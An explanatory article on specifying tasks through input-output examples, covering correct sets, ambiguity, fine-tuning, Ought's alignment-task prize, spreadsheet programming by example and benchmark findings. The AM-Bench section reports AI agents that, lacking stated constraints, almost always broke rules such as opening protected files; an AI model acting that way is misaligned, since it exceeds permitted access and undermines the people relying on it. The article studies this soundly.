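# Specifying Tasks by Input-Output Examples When Many Answers Are Correct

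## What does an example pair tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

Specifying a task by input-output examples means giving a machine some inputs, each paired with an output offered as right, and having it produce outputs for new inputs on the same pattern. The usual alternative is to write a program that sets out the steps from input to output. Examples are useful when nobody can write those steps. A bilingual speaker, for instance, can translate a Spanish sentence in seconds but would struggle to state the rules she used. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe training on labelled examples as the dominant approach in their field until 2019, when researchers turned to typing requests to a language model. Developers now use examples to shape the language models themselves.

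An example pair is one input and one output that someone presents as correct for it. One pair in the textbook matches the Spanish sentence "No tenía lavandería" with the English "It didn't have a laundry facility".

People use such pairs in three ways. Developers train models on them, often on hundreds of thousands. Users put a few pairs in a prompt, above the question they want answered, and the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model itself, so the effect disappears when the conversation ends. Pairs used in these two ways are called demonstrations. Evaluators use pairs as an answer key. They collect questions, have people write the right answer to each, and count how often a system's output agrees. For example, they might check whether a system returns 460 when asked to add 457 and 3. An output kept for this purpose is called a reference answer. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford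 course on language processing, Hashimoto calls comparison with human-written references the standard evaluation for most tasks in the field.

### Tasks and correct sets

A task is a rule that assigns to every input the set of outputs that would be acceptable for it. That set is the input's correct set. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, write it as

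σ(x) = { y : r(x, y) = 1 }

where x is an input, y an output, and r(x, y) equals 1 if y is correct for x and 0 if it is not. By "correct" they mean a complete answer that would earn full credit, which is stricter than a true one. An example pair (x, y) establishes that one particular y belongs to σ(x), assuming that whoever made the pair got it right.

A sum has one correct answer, or a handful if "four hundred and sixty" is allowed alongside "460". A translation has many, and "There was no laundry room" would be one of them for the Spanish sentence above. A proof has far more, because any valid argument is correct and each can be worded in countless ways. Joshi and colleagues call the set of fully correct solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems "unfathomably large", because solutions differ in approach, detail, word choice, spacing and punctuation.

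A eulogy does not fit this scheme well. Some eulogies are better than others, a dull one is still a eulogy, and two mourners would disagree about which ones are unacceptable. Hashimoto says more generally that answers in open-ended writing are better or worse, not simply right or wrong. Joshi and colleagues also let r(x, y) take any value between 0 and 1, and the correct set then consists of the outputs with the highest score. But that would leave only the best possible eulogies, which is a stricter standard than any family needs. Somebody has to choose a minimum acceptable score, and the choice is partly arbitrary.

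The number of correct outputs is a poor guide to how demanding a task is. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the output a user has in mind from the set of outputs the user would accept. They define task specificity as the least information about the imagined output that must be conveyed for the result to be almost surely acceptable. If all outputs are equally likely, specificity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones. With 1,024 possible outputs, a task that accepts only one has a specificity of 10 bits, and a task that accepts 256 has 2 bits. Writing a poem is near the bottom of the scale, and reproducing an exact image is at the top. Proving a theorem has countless correct answers but still ranks high, because valid proofs are a tiny share of all possible texts.

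### What one pair leaves out

Take the task of summarising a paragraph in one sentence, and this input:

> The town council voted 5 to 2 on Tuesday to close Mill Bridge for repairs. In March engineers found cracks in two of its supports. The work will take eight months and cost £2.1 million. Shopkeepers on the east bank expect to lose trade, and the council has promised a free shuttle bus.

The output in the pair is a good summary: "Mill Bridge will close for eight months while the council repairs its cracked supports." A learner that has only this pair lacks the following.

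- The other correct outputs. "The council has voted to shut Mill Bridge for eight months of repairs" would do as well, and so would hundreds of other sentences.
- The wrong outputs. "Mill Bridge will close for good" is false. "The council voted on Tuesday" is true and useless. The pair contains no example of either failure.
- Which correct outputs are better. Some editors would want the cost in the sentence. The pair gives no ranking, and nothing in it shows whether its own summary is the best available or the first passable one that came to the writer.
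- Which features of the input matter. The summary omits the vote, the money and the shopkeepers. Perhaps the writer always leaves out money, or writes for drivers, or had room for one fact and took the most important. Each explanation would select different facts from the next paragraph.
- Which features of the output are accidental. The sentence has fourteen words, opens with the name of the bridge and contains no digits. Any of these could be a house rule, though most likely none of them is.

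Accidental features of the examples matter in practice because a model learns them in training along with everything else. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that a model trained on pairs "will replicate features that it finds" in them.

More pairs fill some of these gaps. If the next forty summaries run from eight words to thirty, the length of fourteen words was chance. If none of them mentions money, the writer probably left the cost out on purpose. But the forty pairs still include no bad summary, and no two summaries of the same paragraph for a learner to rank. Jurafsky and Martin note that preference data, which pair each instruction with one chosen and one rejected response, differ from demonstrations because they also show what not to produce. Even without such data, a learner may do well if it starts from suitable assumptions about what can count as correct, as Joshi and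 colleagues prove.

Examples also differ from instructions in that they cannot leave details of the output open. Wagner and colleagues, writing about verbal requests, give two main reasons why a speaker leaves a detail out of an instruction. The speaker may be indifferent, as with "use any reasonable color scheme", and then any choice will do. Or the speaker has a preference and relies on the listener to infer it; sometimes the speaker discovers the preference only on seeing a result that goes against it. The writer of an example pair has to settle such details in both cases, because every sentence has some length and some first word, and the result looks the same whether she cared about them or not.

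### Three kinds of unclarity

A task can be clear and still have many correct outputs. A request to prove a stated theorem, for example, can be clear even though many different proofs would be correct. Lack of clarity is a separate problem, and researchers distinguish several forms of it.

Task ambiguity arises when a learner's examples and instructions fit more than one task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". Suppose an example pair labels this sentence X. The rule might be to mark sentences that mention an animal, or to mark sentences set outdoors. A second pair that labels "The researcher is in the museum" as Y fits both rules, but a label for "The bear is in the museum" would fit only one.

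An input can be ambiguous even when the task is clear. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the task of deciding whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence does not contain the answer, and more example pairs would not supply it. The textbook's Spanish sentence is also ambiguous, because "tenía" can mean that I, he, she or it had something. Whoever wrote the English side chose "it", presumably because they knew what the sentence was about.

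In an underspecified request, the meaning is plain but a needed fact is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity about which problem the user intends. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a school problem that can illustrate the difference. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed each morning and half a cup each afternoon through December, January and February, and the question is how much seed he needs. The answer is 90 cups. Without the afternoon amount, the question still has only one meaning, but the total could be anything from 45 cups upwards. Huang and colleagues' formal definition is roughly that a request is underspecified if two ways of filling in the unknown facts agree with what it states but lead to different answers. They add that ambiguity tends to be visible because the competing readings are in the text,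 whereas nothing in the text marks a missing fact. A model can assume a value for it and return a confident answer.

*LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks, draws nearly the same distinction. It separates requests with several readings, each of which allows a complete answer, from requests that can't be solved until someone supplies the critical information they lack.

Taken literally, Huang and colleagues' definition would class an ordinary translation request as underspecified, because the request does not determine one output. For tasks with many correct outputs, a better test is whether the missing fact would change which outputs are acceptable. "Summarise this for our newsletter" is underspecified by that test if the writer does not know who reads the newsletter, because drivers need the length of the closure and east-bank shopkeepers would want the shuttle bus. The request usually does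 not need to say whether the summary should run to fourteen words or sixteen. *LHAW* similarly reserves the term "outcome-critical" for omissions that make an agent fail consistently.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

Supervised learning means fitting a model to example pairs. A training procedure gives the model an input, measures how far its output is from the one in the pair, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. Developers hope that, after training on enough pairs, the model will also handle inputs that weren't in any of them.

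Training a language model adjusts the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole summary is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

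Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the model under which the demonstrated outputs are as probable as possible. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives to output y on input x. With m demonstrations, the rule picks the model that makes

π(y₁ | x₁) × π(y₂ | x₂) × … × π(yₘ | xₘ)

as large as possible, which is the same as making

−log π(y₁ | x₁) − log π(y₂ | x₂) − … − log π(yₘ | xₘ)

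as small as possible. Programs use the sum, because a product of thousands of numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Its name is the negative log-likelihood. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, the probability of a text under a model is also, read the other way round, the likelihood of the model given the text. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated output to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest penalties come from demonstrations that the model rates as improbable.

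This expression contains only the demonstrated outputs, not the correct set. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs for an input sum to one, when training raises the probability of the demonstrated Mill Bridge summary, it lowers the combined probability of all other sentences, which include both good and bad summaries.

Supervised fine-tuning usually means applying this rule to a language model that has already been pretrained to predict the next token in billions of words from the web. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, and the continuation is often not a useful answer. When people asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but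 training now scores only the response tokens and treats the instruction as context.

This training is called supervised, although predicting the next token normally counts as learning without supervision. In an earlier draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that each instruction comes with a correct answer or a response. People write some of these pairs by hand. The Aya collection includes 204,000 handwritten pairs from 3,000 volunteers who speak 65 languages between them. Developers obtain many more pairs by fitting older datasets into templates or having language models generate them.

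OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, calls human-written responses "ground truth". The phrase fits a single correct answer like 460 better than one of hundreds of acceptable summaries. Joshi and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as the problem of using demonstrations of correct answers to learn to give one good answer to a new question. In their view, a model can do the task perfectly even if it never reproduces the demonstrator's style or finds most of the possible correct answers to each question.

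## Why are some tasks hard to write down as examples?

Training and testing on example pairs both require somebody who can write the pairs. This is easy for sums and routine for Spanish sentences, but much harder for a lot of professional work. A 2022 competition left an unusually frank record of people trying to write examples for such work.

### A prize for example pairs

The research organisation Ought was developing Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, and wanted to know which parts of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) such a tool could take over. Researchers disagreed about how much AI could help, and Ought suspected that they might have different tasks in mind. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* (2022) offered $200 to $2,000 for each task that Ought accepted into a public dataset.

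Every entry needed a context describing the intended user and what that user was trying to do. It also needed an input type, such as "a link to a paper", an output type, such as "a summary of a paper", and between 2 and 20 example pairs. Ought wanted the pairs for "specifying what the tasks are, not for training models directly". The first readers would be people, who can use background knowledge to fill in details an example leaves out. Ought also didn't expect a tool to reproduce the outputs exactly. A task qualified if outputs "roughly as good" as those in the entry would substantially help the intended user.

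Participants posted their entries as comments under the announcement. One of them, whom the notes call Alex, proposed a tool for people who lack the background to understand an unfamiliar concept. Given a paper, the tool would list the key concepts a reader needs to know first. Alex split the job into finding the difficult concepts in a paper, listing what each one presupposes, and explaining them. Alex then wrote input-output pairs for the first two parts.

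In one example for finding concepts, the input was a blog post about the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who worked together. Alex listed counterfactual impact, Shapley value, funging, leverage and computability as the output. According to a note, "Shapley value" is the obvious single answer, since the post is about it, but Alex probably preferred the list. The note also includes a guess that a model looking for the concept with the most prerequisites would choose computability, which appears only in a footnote. So "high-level concept" could mean the most central idea or the most demanding one, and the list contains both. In the second pair, the output was a set of terms Alex had jotted down while reading a technical report, or, in the note's words, "what Alex happened to think it was worth looking up".

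Listing prerequisites went worse. For "Shapley value" Alex wrote ten entries, which range from "elementary probability" to "fixed cost" and include "utility" twice. Alex had to keep the original post in mind while writing them, and concluded that the input might have to be a concept as used in a particular paper rather than the concept alone. Alex was also unsure how broad the prerequisites should be, and kept wanting to write down broad concepts, although a reader rarely needs the whole of probability theory to follow one argument. Narrow concepts are easier to define and recognise, but some broad prerequisites would never turn up if a user started from the narrow ones and worked down. Alex had no good solution. For computability, Alex began a second layer of prerequisites, deleted it, and left the first layer unfinished. A note above the examples says that Alex found them really difficult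 to write and was not happy with them, and the closing remarks call the choice of prerequisites "pretty intractable".

In another entry, the tool has to apply an abstract proposal to a concrete machine-learning system, for a user who is reading a theoretical paper and wants to know what it would change in practice. In the first pair, the proposal is to penalise complicated models during training, and the system is a language model with a second model, the reporter, trained on its weights. The output is to compare reporters of different designs and penalise each for its total number of weights. Underneath, the author added an "other possible output", which is to count only the weights that are not zero and push training towards setting more of them to zero. The first plan affects which design a researcher chooses, while the second changes how any given design is trained.

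The template had room for one output, but the author needed two. In the next pair, the output field refers to any of the project proposals on a linked web page, "or something similar", instead of giving an answer. That phrase turns the example back into an instruction, because it describes a set of correct answers and a reader can use it only if she already knows what would make a proposal similar enough.

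In a third entry, the tool draws a diagram of a model from a written description. The output may be an image or code in a language such as Mermaid, which turns text into diagrams. In one example, the input describes a model that learns a simple function together with a memorised table of noise, and the author supplied the output both as an image and as Mermaid code. Inputs can also be hard to collect. Published papers contain plenty of diagrams, but the author warned that the relevant description may be scattered among passages on other topics, so someone has to gather it before pairing it with the diagram.

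### What got in the way

The writers often relied on tacit criteria, meaning standards that people apply without being able to state them. An example can convey such a standard only if its author can produce an output that meets it. A bilingual speaker can confidently translate a sentence without stating the rules, but Alex was dissatisfied with the finished lists. Another participant proposed a tool to rate how useful a paper would be for a given problem, and wrote outputs such as "80%" and "63%". The participant admitted in the entry that these percentages were made up, because real ones would have to come from a researcher using the system.

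Some standards apply to many outputs at once, so no single pair can express them. In one entry, the task is to find hidden mistakes in past writing on alignment. Its author thought that a single real discovery would justify checking thousands of false alarms. In the context for its own sample task on research ideas, Ought similarly says that the tool is useful if some ideas are promising, even when others are wrong or incoherent. Someone who saw only the pairs would find a well-argued idea in the output and might reasonably conclude that every output had to be as good.

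It may also be unclear what the input should include. "What is 457 plus 3?" contains everything needed to answer it, but a question about the prerequisites of the Shapley value may require the paper where the reader found the term, and perhaps the reader's educational background. People writing examples already know this context, so they may not notice they left it out, and Alex noticed only after trying to write the outputs.

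The diagram task left the form of the output open, but the author could at least name two acceptable formats. An open form is harder to notice when the output is free text. In the Alignment Forum copy of *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, two consecutive outputs begin with "What I'm most excited". A reader of the two pairs cannot tell whether the phrase is the writer's habit or part of the form the writer wanted.

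A separate difficulty is that the same input can call for different outputs for different people. For example, a mathematician and a newcomer need different prerequisites for the same paper. One participant's task was to list the ideas in a paper that are new to a particular researcher, so each input included the researcher's notes on everything they had read so far. This makes the right answer much more definite, but it also makes the examples more work to write. The participant apologised that they were sparse, since each one required summarising several posts.

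Examples can be easy to write even when a task has many correct answers. One participant posted ten pairs that match a problem in someone's life with "obvious but useful advice". For example, someone who keeps putting off an email is advised to have a friend sit with them while they write it. The problem fits in a sentence or two, the advice needs no special knowledge of the person, and almost any sensible suggestion is acceptable. In Wagner and colleagues' terms, the task has low specificity. The participant reported having already taught Elicit the task with this data, but the report was informal and nobody measured how good Elicit's advice was.

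A larger collection, *DOLOMITES* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), put more of the specification into prose. The researchers asked 266 professionals in 25 fields to describe writing tasks they do regularly, and kept 519 of the tasks. The professionals filled in a template with an objective, a procedure explained as if to a novice, named sections for the input and output, and notes on good practice, common mistakes and missing context. For example, a biologist's entry on writing a protocol for a toxicity test requires at least two paragraphs on the test conditions, a complete list of materials and a numbered list of steps. A note adds that the protocol must explain how to treat the resulting data.

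A language model drafted up to ten example pairs for each task, using documents from the web, and the professional who had proposed the task corrected them. This produced 1,857 pairs, fewer than four per task on average. Malaviya and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the template. They wanted work that professionals do in much the same way each time, with a standard kind of input and output, and they excluded anything involving images. For a lesson plan or a patent application, professionals have already settled many of the questions that Alex could not. Even so, some gaps remained. In an entry on writing plans of care, a physiotherapist warned that relevant information may be absent from both the patient's history and the physical examination.

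### What missing information costs

Experiments on incomplete requests give some idea of how much such gaps worsen results. Researchers take a request that states everything needed, remove part of it or make part of it vague, and compare the results. These experiments test instructions and questions, not example pairs, but the same kinds of information are missing.

The largest of these experiments, published in October 2026, tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks, including audio transcription, file permissions and sales reports, from two existing benchmarks. For each task they wrote a complete request and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context means the inputs and working information the agent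 needs, and constraints are the rules about what it may do or open. They ran five models on every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run was complete if it produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the original rules. A run succeeded if it was both. The table gives averages over all combinations of model and harness.

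| Version of the request | Complete (%) | Compliant (%) | Successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was unclear. When the context was unclear, they also accomplished less, while using on average about 66,600 more tokens per run than with the full request. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with the full request but almost always broke a rule. This last result matters for example pairs because a finished output rarely shows which constraints applied. A draft meeting invitation shows the proposed times, but not which confidential files the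 writer left unopened.

The size of these effects depends on the scoring, because Huang and colleagues judged every version against the intention behind the full request. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number, while the version with an ambiguous goal is to pick "a suitable summary" of the file. An agent that wrote two accurate sentences about the file would have answered the ambiguous request reasonably but failed the test. The low scores for unclear goals therefore measure how rarely agents arrived at the hidden intention, and some of the failed runs may have contained good work.

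The zero for missing constraints needs more caution. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops this prohibition, but it also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages behaviour that the scoring counts as a violation. Their instructions for writing the variants permitted such encouragement in general, so the zero partly reflects misleading guidance as well as the missing rules.

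Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody answered, so some of the incomplete runs were sensible pauses. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the team replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average on the full request. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information.

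In *LHAW*, researchers at Scale AI used a language model to identify separate pieces of information in a request, deleted one or two, and ran agents on the result. They also let agents question a simulated user who knew what had been deleted. They classed an omission as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. Of 233 altered requests drawn from one benchmark of office work, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign.

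The remaining 18 had become new tasks. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. An agent that returns all users has followed the request as written. It has no sign that anything is missing, so it has no reason to ask.

On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require several software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when it had the full request. It solved 47% when information was missing, and 78% when it could also ask a simulated user for that information. GPT-5.2 scored 100%, 42% and 74% under the same three conditions. The drops are large partly because the researchers chose tasks that leading models could already solve, then selected the altered versions so that half were outcome-critical. The partial recovery is more informative, because the simulated user could supply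 exactly what was missing and the models still did not return to their original scores. Poor questions may explain part of the shortfall. Many questions combined several requests, and failed runs more often showed signs that the agent had asked too little.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether vague information is worse than none. *LHAW* found, in tests with one model, that replacing details with phrases such as "the file" could be particularly damaging. Agents made confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask. In AM-Bench, missing information led to lower success than ambiguous information for goals, context and constraints. Part of the difference comes from unanswered questions, since noticing a gap helps an agent only if somebody responds. When Huang and colleagues gave credit for the questions, estimated success was higher with a missing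 goal than with an ambiguous one (36.6% against 31.6%), but it was still lower with missing context or constraints than with ambiguous ones.

Those experiments remove information from carefully written requests. Ordinary people leave it out unprompted, especially when a picture seems to make the meaning obvious. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) filtered about 86,000 candidates down to 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities. One person had taken down a ceiling hook, found a metal part still attached, and asked, "How do I remove this?" The researchers had a language model rewrite every question to state the missing information, and people checked the rewrites. The hook question became how to take out the metal fitting that remains after removing a white ring-shaped hanger from the ceiling.

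The team scored answers against short checklists, and a judge model marked each point as met, partly met or not met. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in the comparison, went from 21.2% to 43.0%. All six models that answered both versions scored higher on the rewritten questions, by between 8 and 22 points. A pilot with 100 questions in English found smaller gains of 3 to 7 points.

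Even with web search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions, slightly less than it scored on the rewritten ones without search. Choi and colleagues explain that "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for until someone has worked out what "this" refers to.

That explanation also suggests that part of the improvement came from the rewriter doing some of the recognition. The rewriting rules called for describing the picture in words and checking the names of products and games online. A question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that names the game and the character who sets the quest, so the model answering it no longer had to recognise either. In many of these cases the photograph already made clear what the person meant, and the question was incomplete only as text. The filtering also removed questions that earlier models had answered well, so the remaining questions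 were harder than those the communities ordinarily produce.

Some of the information people left out of their words was not in the picture either. When shown orange bags beside a rural road, models identified them as safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know that the bags hold sand for winter snow. Using forum questions and their accepted answers as ready-made example pairs leaves out knowledge that the people who wrote them shared.

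### When the output has no fixed form

Even with complete information, the person specifying a task has to decide what a good output looks like. The IBM Research paper *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) calls a task ill-defined when its "goals, constraints, or evaluation criteria are under-specified, ambiguous, or inherently subjective". Success then depends on interpretation or judgement instead of a fixed objective standard. This definition covers both requests that lack necessary facts and clear requests whose results people judge differently.

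One of their two cases closely resembles the diagram task from Ought's prize. A model receives a description of how several pieces of software exchange messages, and must produce a Mermaid sequence diagram that shows the messages in order. In one test, a user uploads a document through a mobile app, the app passes it to a server, and the server checks the user's identity with another service. The description also calls for an error message if the user lacks permission or the file is too large. Several diagrams could represent this correctly. The diagram a model produced had various kinds of faults, including misplaced error handling and inconsistent markers for when each participant is active.

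Zhou and Shbita therefore scored such diagrams separately for syntax, logic, completeness, error handling and other qualities, using two judge models. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved some of these scores, but not consistently, and the overall score did not rise. Adjusting the prompt raised the logic score from 67.7 to 80.6 for one small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 58.9 to 73.9 for another, Granite 3.3-8B-Instruct, but the overall score fell in both cases. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the changes that improved logic may have made the diagrams less complete, although they do not give the separate figures that would confirm it. Somebody who saw only the overall score would have rejected the adjustments, even if they needed correct logic most.

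A fixed output form avoids much of this difficulty. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, consists of requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. In one item, the model must write a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation, using the letter "i" no more than twice. The program counts the letter but does not check whether the response is a story.

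Zhou and Shbita tried a baseline that ignores the request and always outputs "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. "AAA" satisfies the rule about the letter "i" perfectly. They conclude that IFEval scores can overestimate how well a model follows instructions, because the rules cover the surface of the text, not its content. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who rephrased or reordered the instructions and found that scores on the test fell by up to 61.8%.

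There is still a good case for the fixed form, and much of the evidence for it is in the same paper. Of the six benchmarks that Zhou and Shbita compare, IFEval is the only one they class as objective and reproducible. The others rely wholly or partly on judge models. ComplexBench scores, for example, varied by up to 2% when the same judge model rescored the same outputs with different random seeds. A program that counts letters returns the same count every time, and anyone who disputes a result can repeat it. The "AAA" baseline shows that a system can earn some points without attempting the task, but its score of 17.55 is low, so it doesn't show that IFEval fails to separate good models from bad ones.

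Zhou and Shbita recommend using programs for whatever a program can decide and leaving the rest to judges with narrow, stated criteria. For Ought's diagram task, that would mean requiring Mermaid code and running it through a parser, which rejects malformed code before anyone looks at the logic. But this requirement would also rule out a clear hand-drawn figure, which the researcher who asked for a diagram might have been happy with.

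## How many different tasks fit the same examples?

A learner given example pairs has to work out which task they came from, and usually many tasks would have produced the same pairs. Each new example can rule out some of these tasks. The more often the wrong tasks give the same outputs as the right one, the more examples it takes to rule them out.

### Counting the survivors

Take a simple case in which a learner labels sentences X or Y and has N candidate rules, one of which is right. An example eliminates every rule that would have given the other label. Suppose each wrong rule agrees with the right one on half of all sentences, and the examples are random sentences. A wrong rule then survives one example with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and k with probability 1/2ᵏ. Since there are N − 1 wrong rules, the expected number of survivors after k examples is

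(N − 1) / 2ᵏ

With 1,000 candidates, an average of about one wrong rule (999/1,024) survives ten examples. The average is 0.06 after fourteen examples and first drops below 0.05 after fifteen, when it is 0.03. The probability that any wrong rule survives can't be higher than that average, so after fifteen examples it is at most about 3%.

Adding candidates makes little difference. Doubling N costs one more example, and a million candidates need only 25. Similarity between the rules matters much more. If a wrong rule agrees with the right one on a share p of inputs, the expected number of survivors is (N − 1) × pᵏ. For 1,000 candidates this gives:

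| Share of inputs on which each wrong rule agrees with the right one | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 90% | 94 |
| 99% | 986 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

The last row describes features that always occur together. If the sentences about animals are also the only ones set outdoors, then "mark the animals" and "mark the outdoor scenes" give the same labels, and even a million such sentences would not separate them. The learner needs either an example where the two rules disagree, such as a sentence about a bear in a museum, or a statement of the rule in words.

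Tasks with many correct outputs are also harder to identify from examples, because an example rules out a candidate task only if its output would be incorrect for that task. Every accurate one-sentence summary of the Mill Bridge story is a correct output for "Write one true sentence about the paragraph", so no good summary can rule that task out, even though "The council voted on Tuesday" would also be correct. Forty good summaries in a row do make the task less plausible, because someone who was happy with any true sentence would probably have written a useless one by then. But this is an inference about how the writer chooses outputs, which is not part of the counting argument.

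### Programs that fit a few spreadsheet cells

In programming by example, a user types the outputs she wants for a few rows of a spreadsheet, and a tool looks for a program that produces them and uses it to fill in the other rows. Microsoft Excel 2013 included such a tool, Flash Fill, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the first mass-market product of its kind.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a case from an Excel help forum. A user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from cluttered lines of text. An expert used her first examples to write a program that took the twelve characters after the first "]", but it failed on a line with no bracket. The second program looked for the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a line that contained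 the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and it worked on every line.

The expert could also have required digits instead of any characters, or required the number to start with 865. These programs differ, but they may well have given the same outputs on every line in her spreadsheet. Gulwani concludes that a tool only has to narrow the candidates until they all agree on the inputs the user actually has, even if it never finds the one true program.

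The number of candidates can be enormous. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) lists five ways to extract "706" from "425-706-7709": as the second number, the second-to-last run of letters or digits, the text between the first and last hyphens, the first number with a hyphen on each side, or the first number that follows a number and a hyphen. In a version of the paper's tool that could also look things up in tables, 10²⁰ expressions typically fit the examples. By the formula above, that many candidates would need 71 examples. The tool needed at most three on each of more than 50 test problems, and only one on 70% of them.

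The tool needed so few examples partly because a wrong program rarely produces the right string by luck, whereas a wrong rule for X and Y has an even chance of giving the right letter. Many of the programs that fit the examples also give identical outputs on the user's rows. The tool chooses among the rest with a ranking that favors programs with fewer parts, positions defined by a pattern over fixed positions such as "the fifth character", and text copied from the input over inserted fixed text. These preferences are assumptions about what people usually want. Gulwani admits that some are subjective, but reports that they work well. In tests of his 2011 tool on more than 100 problems, none took more than four rounds of correction or ten examples. Most of the problems came from help forums or Microsoft's product team, and he had designed the tool's programming language after studying such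 forums, so other users' tasks may be harder.

When the surviving programs give different outputs for a cell, the tool fills in the output of the highest-ranked program and highlights the cell for the user to check. It can also handle some mistakes in the examples, which plain elimination can't, because one wrong example eliminates the right rule. One user wrote "Kimberley, J." as the output for Kimberly Jones. No program in the tool's language fitted all the examples, so the tool set that row aside, found a program that fitted the others, and suggested "Kimberly, J." as a correction.

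When two features coincide in the data, the tool can rely on the wrong one and still give correct answers. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". For a few pages, he entered the number of visits if the address contained that word and zero if it didn't. The tool's language had no test for the word "pictures", so his rule wasn't among the candidates, but the tool still filled in the column correctly. Gulwani found that the program counted slashes. Every picture page in the list had six slashes in its address, and no other page did. A page directly inside the pictures folder would have had five, so the program would have entered zero for it.

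### People and models on ambiguous examples

Language models have no explicit list of candidate tasks, so experimenters have to infer from the models' answers how well they narrow the choice. Tamkin and colleagues built an early test of this, AmbiBench, in 2022. It contains six labelling tasks in three pairs, and each sentence can be labelled by either task in its pair. The first pair is whether the subject is human and whether the location is indoors; the second is whether the sentence mentions a religious leader and whether its pronoun is male or female; and the third is whether it contains a proper noun and whether it contains a negation.

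In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels fitted either of two features, then labelled a third. Some received an instruction that named the intended feature, while others saw "[category withheld]" in place of the name. With the feature named, people labelled every sentence correctly in all but one task, and OpenAI's two best models at the time came close. Most other models did poorly even with the full instruction. With the feature withheld, participants could normally only guess, and most scores were about 50%. People still scored 100% on the negation task, probably because "may not" stands out to human readers. Like the spreadsheet tool's ranking, this kind of preference helps if the person who set the task shares it, but misleads if they meant the proper noun.

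A second experiment gave participants up to twenty examples but no informative instruction. Participants labelled each sentence and then saw the right answer. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, the calculated performance of an ideal learner. Such a learner guesses until the examples settle the task and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently, the first example leaves both possible, and each later one has a 50% chance of ruling one out. After six examples, the task would still be unsettled only about 3% of the time.

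People and models all did considerably worse than the oracle, even though the later examples contained all the information they needed. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, which surprised the researchers. They warn against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted. The test was also much easier than most real tasks because it involved only two features.

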